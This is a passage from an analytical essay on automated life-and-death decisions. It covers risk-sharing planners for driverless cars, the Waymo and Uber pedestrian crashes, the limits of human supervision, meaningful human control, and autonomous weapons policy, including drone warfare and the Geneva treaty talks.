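With slightly more room, a car may have a real choice. The numbers in this example are invented. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian, who would then have a 5% chance of dying, so her overall risk of death is 4.5%. If the car swerves, it misses her but has a 20% chance of hitting a cyclist who was otherwise in no danger. The car would be going faster than if it had braked in its lane, so the cyclist would have a 15% chance of dying if hit, and an overall risk of death of 3%.

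| Rule | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | 0.045 | 0.030 | Swerve |
| Protect people who are not involved | Cyclist stays safe | Cyclist's risk rises to 0.030 | Brake |
| Limit the risk to the worst-off person | 0.045, for the pedestrian | 0.030, for the cyclist | Swerve |

One way to protect the worst-off person, used by Geisslinger and colleagues, is to consider how bad an injury would be and ignore how likely it is. In this example, that would favour braking, because a collision would be three times as deadly for the cyclist as for the pedestrian.

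Prediction errors could also change the result. If the planner estimated the chance of hitting the cyclist at 0.2 but the true chance was above 0.3, swerving would be the more dangerous option overall. An error of that size is plausible when a cyclist has just noticed the car and might brake, turn or freeze. A planner that discounted the pedestrian's risk by more than a third because she had crossed illegally would also stay in its lane and brake.

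### Planners that count everyone's risk

Geisslinger and colleagues gave their planner explicit rules for dividing risk among road users. Its risk score for each path combines the average risk to all road users, the differences in risk between them, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer. The score gives less weight to people who helped create the danger, though never zero. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may take a path above that limit, such as a tight overtake of a cyclist, only if it has no acceptable alternative. In such an emergency, it ignores progress and comfort and compares paths on risk alone.

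The researchers ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car itself faced similar risk under the ethical and selfish planners, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much less under the ethical one. The results for simulated injuries were less clear. There were few accidents, and some of the harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. The researchers left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

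They gave every principle equal weight and left the final values to public debate. Those values matter a lot, as the invented example shows. If the formula counts only the pedestrian and the cyclist and leaves out responsibility, equal weights give braking a score of 0.118 and swerving 0.195. The car picks the lower score, so it brakes. The formula also has an exponent that shrinks the influence of the worst possible harm. Raising it from 1 to 2 changes the scores to 0.070 and 0.068, and the car swerves. If the average also includes an unharmed passenger, the car goes back to braking. An engineer could easily make either change while tuning the software, without realising that it determined who would be in danger.

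Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner for estimating every risk from the car's own perspective. For example, a driverless car passing through another driver's blind spot may have a clear view of that driver, who doesn't know the car is there. The criticism is weaker for severity, because the harm formula gives a light road user a larger share of the impact than a heavy one.

Their own planner also estimates how well other people can predict the car. In a merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers were fairly certain what it would do, and slowed down to wait for a wider gap when they were less certain. Besides the egoistic and collective settings, they tried an "altruistic" one that counted only the risk to others. It produced the highest total risk of the three because it put the car in so much danger.

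Li and Okhrin applied similar principles to a driving program that learns by trial and error. They trained it on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 new ones. A version trained without a penalty for risk imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users, on the researchers' scale. Under the strictest limit on risk, the average was 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.071 for an ethical version. The ethical version was also safer for the car itself, with a risk of 0.029 compared with 0.041 for the selfish version.

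That last advantage is not dependable, because the selfish version had the lower risk to itself under the loosest limit, and the results varied widely around all of these averages. The training also calculated the chance of hitting pedestrians and cyclists from their real paths, with some random error added, and a car on the road does not have that information.

The three projects suggest that a car can protect other people considerably with little added risk to its passengers. But all three are simulations, and they mostly measure the car's performance with the same kind of risk estimate that the car was trying to minimise. If that estimate is wrong about how pedestrians behave or how badly a collision injures them, the driving and the evaluation will both be wrong in the same direction.

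### When one trained network drives

An engineer can look up the weight that a written cost function gives to hitting a pedestrian. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking contains no such number, only a huge set of learned values.

Tesla trains its system as one continuous network. According to Teslarati, Tesla vice president Elluswamy wrote that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems". One of his examples is whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He argues that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value.

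Recordings of human driving show what people did, which is not always what they would defend. If many drivers in the recordings pass cyclists too closely, a network that imitates them will probably do the same. Fatal emergencies are rare, so the network has few examples of the situations that worry people most.

Developers can also train a network in simulation with rewards and penalties, as Waymo does. An outsider could inspect the values of those rewards and penalties if the company released them, but the trained network may not follow them exactly, particularly in situations that were rare in training.

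Anyone who wants to know the rule must therefore infer it from the car's behaviour. A tester could run the same simulated scene thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, such as whether the person beside the car is on a bicycle or in a van. If the car consistently leaves the cyclist less room, it is shifting risk towards cyclists, whether or not anybody intended this. The simulated traffic needs to respond to the car, so Waymo considers simple replays of recorded traffic insufficient. Even good simulations cover only the scenes the testers or their software generate, and a new version of the network may behave differently.

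Waymo's validation layer brings back some explicit limits by checking every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. It blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo considers such a layer essential because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision. However, the layer also uses AI, so it may not be fully transparent either. Blocking dangerous paths works only while a safe one exists. If every path risks a collision, some part of the system still has to rank them.

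### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes five vehicles lined up at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

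Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB account also reports the 17 mph speed and the braking but gives no speed at impact, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures come only from Waymo.

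If those figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the girl a much worse injury, but they cover only what happened after she appeared. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of how Waymo's software would handle reconstructed fatal collisions, distinguishes between avoiding a dangerous situation and responding to one. Waymo's comparison concerns the response. It compares the car with an attentive human in the same position, and leaves out whether a careful person would have approached more slowly.

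If the car had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. For a given rate of braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 17² − 6², or 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15², or 225. This holds for any rate of braking, but it assumes that she would have appeared at the same distance and that the reaction time would have been the same.

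The school zone's 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph, so the car was well within the law. NHTSA opened an investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2026) into whether the car nevertheless showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, when other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. A model of human drivers that Waymo released later that year could help answer this question, because Waymo (2026) says it can represent a driver who anticipates a hazard as well as one who reacts to it.

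NHTSA is also examining what the Waymo car did after the impact, which matters because a Cruise driverless car dragged an injured pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The Waymo car stopped almost immediately. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give a probable cause.

The dispute is about the speed the software set several seconds before the crash, when it had not detected the girl. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the car had to choose between hitting her and hitting somebody else.

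### How often does a real dilemma arise?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often driverless cars must choose whom to hit. Crash reports cannot provide one because they record what the car did, not the paths its software rejected. They do show that in many serious crashes the car had few options.

In Los Angeles in September 2026, an SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and hit a Waymo car that was slowing to yield, according to the company's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Machine Record also documents a crash in Miami Beach that July, in which another car struck a cyclist during a U-turn and sent the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. None of these reports describes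 a choice between victims, though three crashes are too few to establish a rate.

Many other crashes are trivial. Waymo estimates that 43% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. That figure excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who would be most affected by a car's choice of path.

Some critics conclude that trolley cases are a distraction. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that none of the ethical problems with driverless cars is a trolley problem, and that people should instead question the engineers who choose the software's objectives. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a researcher calls the idea of a car deciding whose life is more valuable "deeply flawed" and says manufacturers see themselves as programming cars to be safe.

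In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 experts with a more ordinary problem. A driverless car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, which it may not cross. The opposite lane is empty, but the car can't see a safe place to pass, and its passenger is on the way to an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first, but accepted that a car might sometimes break a traffic rule for a good reason. Although nobody in this scenario is about to die, waiting delays the passenger, squeezing past endangers the cyclist, and crossing the line could endanger someone coming the other way.

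The critics are probably right that a car will seldom have to choose between two near-certain deaths, but the weights still matter because a car divides risk on every trip, as in Goodall's example of the truck and the small car. Waymo's cars alone have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If, for illustration, one setting added a one-in-ten-million chance per mile of injuring a cyclist, it would injure about 20 more cyclists over that distance. Each crash would look like an ordinary accident, so investigators could detect the pattern only by comparing large numbers of crashes.

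## Why can no person supervise the decision as it is made?

A sudden hazard leaves too little time for a person to supervise the decision. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. Unless the car brakes, it reaches her in 0.9 seconds, before even an attentive driver can react. A supervisor would also have to judge whether the software was going to respond to her, and take over if it wasn't.

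### How long it takes to step in

People who have let the car drive need even longer to respond. Researchers usually measure their takeover time from the car's request for help to the driver's first action at the wheel or pedals. According to a review by Liang (2025), the average is 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues looked for what affects how quickly drivers take control from an automated car. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were quicker if the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, if the situation was urgent, or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, though drivers on a real road have seldom had such recent practice.

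Drivers take over faster when they have less warning, but not by enough to make up for the lost time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. By that estimate, cutting the warning from seven seconds to three would make drivers only about one second faster. The effect may disappear when the warning is very short.

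The averages also do not show how long the slowest people took, though these people matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some participants may have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions are outliers. They add that the meta-analysis did not measure how well people drove after taking over.

The table compares how much warning each possible supervisor would need to stop a car travelling at 30 mph. The figures are based on firm braking, which stops the car in the distance it would otherwise cover in about one second. For a remote supervisor, they also include an assumed 0.3 seconds for the mobile network to deliver the video and return a command, which could take much longer with a poor signal.

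| Who brakes | Delay before braking | Warning needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The car's software | 0.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Attentive driver | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Attentive person at a distance | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Driver who has to take over | 2.7 s | 3.7 s |

Neither the software nor any of the three people in the table could stop the car within 0.9 seconds. The software could slow it down before the impact, but the people would not yet have touched the brake.

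Takeover times also leave out the hardest part of the job, which is noticing an emergency without being alerted. Most experiments start timing when the car requests a takeover. But a car that has detected an emergency can brake faster than it can alert the driver, and if it hasn't detected the emergency, it won't send an alert at all. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of real trips with driver assistance, found that many drivers step in without any request, so there is no obvious moment to start timing them.

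### What remote staff can do

Remote assistance works for problems such as a stuck car, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm. In the Santa Monica crash, the remote worker stepped in only after the car had hit the girl.

Watching every trip would be a different job and would take far more people. Waymo provides about half a million rides a week. If we assume that a ride lasts 20 minutes on average, about 1,000 of its cars are carrying passengers at any moment, averaged over the week. The company would need about 1,000 people on shift day and night to watch one car each, and perhaps twice as many to watch the empty cars too. Even then, each person would need almost three seconds of warning to stop a car from 30 mph.

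### The crash in Tempe

Some hazards develop over several seconds, which gives a person in the car a chance to step in. One such hazard led to the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly the speed limit of 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's own data:

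| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Kept going |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle driving along the next lane | Kept going |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Kept going |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Kept going |
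| 2.5 | Bicycle riding along the next lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Had no room to steer around her, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors tracked her throughout. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training for supervisors covered jaywalkers.

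Uber had built in the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the wait, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The supervisor was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her when the wait began. If the car still could not avoid a crash after the wait, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Besides the wait, Uber had limited how sharply the car's braking could increase. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. Braking as hard as the road allowed, after a delay of 0.2 seconds, would have cut the impact speed to about 14 mph.

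The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

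Vasquez could not have reacted in time once the software recognised the emergency, but she could have acted earlier if she had been watching the road. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in clear view under the streetlights. The NTSB estimated that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Tempe is therefore a poor example of a crash too fast for anyone to prevent.

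Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout. But her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

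### Why watching a reliable machine dulls attention

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine less carefully as they come to rely on it. Researchers have found this complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at noticing failures when they are rare, so a supervisor becomes less likely to notice a failure as the machine improves.

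Supervising a self-driving test car can become very dull. If the car averaged 25 mph and needed a person to intervene once every 10,000 miles, its supervisor would watch for 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between emergencies, and would then have to react within a couple of seconds. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

Ordinary drivers have the same difficulty with driver assistance. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes a 22-year-old who told authorities he had fallen asleep while his car was in self-driving mode.

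Employers can counteract complacency to some extent. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and monitored their attention in real time. It also cut the top speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, which gives a supervisor more time to react and makes a crash less severe. These measures might well have saved Herzberg, but even a fully attentive supervisor would be too slow for a hazard that lasts less than a second.

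### Who took the blame?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its staff ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. It also found that Herzberg had contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and Arizona by not overseeing the testing properly.

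Uber had good reason to expect this kind of failure. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 supervisors breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked the video from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars.

The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local office had worked with Uber. She found no basis for charging the company. She thought the collision video probably misrepresented what had happened, and recommended that an expert analyze what someone in the driver's seat could have seen. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The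 prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in Vasquez's position "moral crumple zones". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a nominal supervisor similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the company or its technology. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

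This criticism is only partly fair in Vasquez's case. She had accepted a job watching the road, and she could probably have prevented the death if she had done it. Uber also faced consequences, settling with Herzberg's family and losing its permission to test in Arizona. But the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least influence over the software, the staffing and the decision to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking. The criticism would be much stronger if a company blamed a supervisor for a hazard that lasted one second.

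### A death on a California freeway

Eight years later, at about 2:35 am on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. The car also had a legal supervisor, this time an ordinary driver. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the 26-year-old driver told police the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode, which is driver assistance despite its name.

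The California Highway Patrol reviewed the car's dashcam video and said the car was travelling at 70 mph when it braked and steered left, but its right front corner still hit the man. At least one other vehicle then hit him and did not stop. Officers did not ticket the Tesla driver at the scene, but prosecutors could still bring charges if the investigation finds the driver responsible.

At 70 mph, a car covers 47 metres in the 1.5 seconds that an attentive driver needs to react. The man may have come into view too late for anyone to stop, or the driver may have missed a chance to slow down earlier. The police account does not include the distance at which he became visible, so it is unclear which happened.

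It is also unclear who was driving in the last moments. 凤凰网's *特斯拉美国FSD再陷致命事故* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the information about self-driving mode came mainly from the driver's statement to police. By 5 November, the police had not published any findings from the car's data or decided who was at fault. Either the software or the driver could have done the braking and steering seen in the video.

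The car's data could answer some of these questions if investigators obtain and publish it. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another fatal crash. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the public version was redacted. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether a supervisor failed to act, acted too late or never had a chance to act.

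### Control without a supervisor

Even if nobody can step in during the last second, people could still control the car by other means. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions for it, neither of which requires anyone to be watching.

The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. For example, if a cyclist has a good reason to want more space, a car that meets this condition gives her more space. The tracing condition requires that what the machine does can be traced back to at least one person who designed or operates it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

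An implanted defibrillator comes close to meeting both conditions, because it responds to the patient's reason for having it, and a doctor who understands the device chose its settings.

Uber's test car had a human supervisor but did badly on both conditions. Its software gave too little weight to Herzberg's interest in crossing safely, because it did not allow for anyone crossing there. It also delayed braking, partly to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing. The engineers who built in the delay relied on the supervisor to pay attention, but managers seldom checked whether supervisors did. On this theory, Uber had lost meaningful control of the car before Vasquez looked down.

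### An attempt to build it

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, tried to turn the tracking condition into software. In their simulation, a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road and may not enter the opposite lane. The program continuously scores how well the car is serving three parties, from 0 to 1:

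- The policymaker wants the car to obey the rules. This score drops as the car moves over the centre line.
- The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. This score drops if the car comes within 8 metres, and drops further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds.
- The driver wants to get there quickly. This score drops after 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

If any score falls below 0.7, the program makes the car search for a new path, and the planner can then relax the ban on using the opposite lane. Without the program, the car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, so the car overtook and finished in 18 seconds. All three scores had returned to 1 by the end.

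The result shows that software can respond to several people's reasons and record which one prompted a change, but not that overtaking was right. The driver's impatience triggered the manoeuvre, which temporarily lowered the other two scores. By the researchers' formula, the policymaker's score also falls below 0.7 once the car is about 1.8 metres over the line, so a wide overtake could trigger another search for a path. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their program detects such conflicts but doesn't resolve them, and that it can't judge oncoming traffic or poor visibility as a human driver would.

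The researchers tested a single scenario, which unfolded over many seconds. Their program waits for a driver to become impatient, so we can learn little from it about an emergency that lasts one second. During the trip, no one consulted the people whose reasons the program tracks, because the researchers had already set the distances, times and thresholds, partly from studies of real cyclists and drivers.

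### Does this replace supervision or redefine it?

Suryana and colleagues call their program "supervision", but no person is watching the car or able to stop it. Meaningful human control replaces supervision, in the ordinary sense of the word, of the individual decision with control over the policy behind it. This is still a real form of control, and people have time for it because they exercise it while they design, test and approve the car.

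It also gives up the chance that an attentive supervisor will catch a mistake no designer expected, as Vasquez could have done. A program that checks the car against a list of reasons can catch only what its designers thought to include, and it depends on the same sensors as the car. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a stationary object, the program may give the car a perfect score while it drives towards her.

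The tracing condition could also produce another scapegoat if a company named an engineer as the responsible person and carried on as before. But naming someone isn't enough to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition, which requires the person to understand the system. That may be very hard for a car that runs on a large trained network, because even the network's developers can't fully explain its choices.

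A regulator could check for that understanding by asking the responsible person to predict what the car will do in simulated emergencies, including some the developers have not seen, and then running the simulations. If the predictions are often wrong, nobody at the company understands the car well enough to control it in this sense.

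## How does the road differ from the battlefield?

Awad and colleagues expected machines to start making unsupervised life-and-death decisions on ordinary roads rather than in a distant war. Such decisions may have begun in both places in 2020. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in Phoenix that October. Earlier that year, Libyan government forces had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts how some analysts concluded from a UN report that the drone was fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes. The evidence for fully autonomous weapons has since become stronger.

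### Weapons that select their own targets

The US military classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* matches these categories to the common phrases "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop".

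*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine have both deployed drones that recognise targets and guide themselves towards them, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (První zprávy, 2026) describes Ukrainian tests that six of seven drone manufacturers passed. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away, and finish the attack without its pilot.

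In that system the operator still decides whether to start the automatic attack. But a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time a soldier could surrender or a civilian could walk up to the target. If jamming has cut the radio link, nobody can call off the attack.

Some drones appear to choose the target as well. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, according to Just Security. Ukrainian forces intercepted one on the Pokrovsk front that October, Frontliner reported in *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.

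Ukraine may have been the first country to kill soldiers with fully autonomous drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons.

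The best physical evidence comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). They found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreck, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Experts cited in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

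The software shows that the drone could recognise objects, but an operator may still have pointed it at the petrol station. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, and Kokhanovskyy works in the drone industry, so neither is a neutral witness. The Zaporizhzhia drone also seems to have missed its target. If so, three people died because the attack failed, not because software had selected them.

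### What American policy requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander might therefore comply by carefully choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

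The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation. Other requirements are firmer. The military must show that a weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use it must follow the law of war. The directive does not apply to mines, although they were among the first machines to kill without supervision.

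Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. No report contradicts this, but the Pentagon has not said so directly. The boundary between categories is also uncertain. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is hard to say whether the commander or the drones selected those targets. Driverless cars raise the same difficulty, but over years instead of minutes.

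The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon issued a major revision in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that (DefenseScoop, 2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' judgement. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the one from 2023. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026).

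### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met there. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most support. Jurist reports that the parties instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide whether it will be binding only after that.

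The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. It had earlier argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding agreement. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting.

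The campaign group Stop Killer Robots did its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that either support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. The UN Secretary-General and Pope Leo XIV had called for stricter rules before the UN conference, according to Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026).

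The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, and said it regretted the outcome of the conference. Three days afterward, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, given that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty impossible.

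Russia is right that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Treaty supporters don't dispute this, but they doubt that someone who releases such a weapon can know enough about its future targets to obey those laws. Two years is also a long time at the current pace of development. The Ukrainian defence cluster that ran the drone tests said successful hits with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of 2026 and September.

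### A thousand targets in a day

Having a person approve each strike may not help much if there are too many to examine. Palantir's Maven system uses AI to help find and prioritise targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

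People may have spent much longer than 86 seconds on each target. If 50 teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target, and planners may have studied many of the targets before the war. But if one senior officer reviewed every strike, that officer had less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleeping. Outsiders can't judge how carefully people reviewed the strikes without knowing how many reviewers there were and what they could see.

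One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored, according to press reports described by Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

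If old intelligence was the main cause, more time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to get newer information. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 also trusted wrong information. In both wars, the law could attribute the decision to a person even if that person had little chance of noticing the mistake.

### Death as the aim or as a side effect

A weapon is meant to kill the right person, whereas a car is meant to avoid hitting anyone. One way to test whether a death is part of a plan is to ask whether the plan would fail if the victim escaped. A drone attack on a soldier fails if he escapes. But if a car swerves towards a cyclist to avoid three pedestrians and the cyclist jumps clear, the manoeuvre still succeeds. Many moral traditions treat intended deaths as harder to justify than foreseen but unintended ones, so this difference makes deaths caused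 by the car easier to justify.

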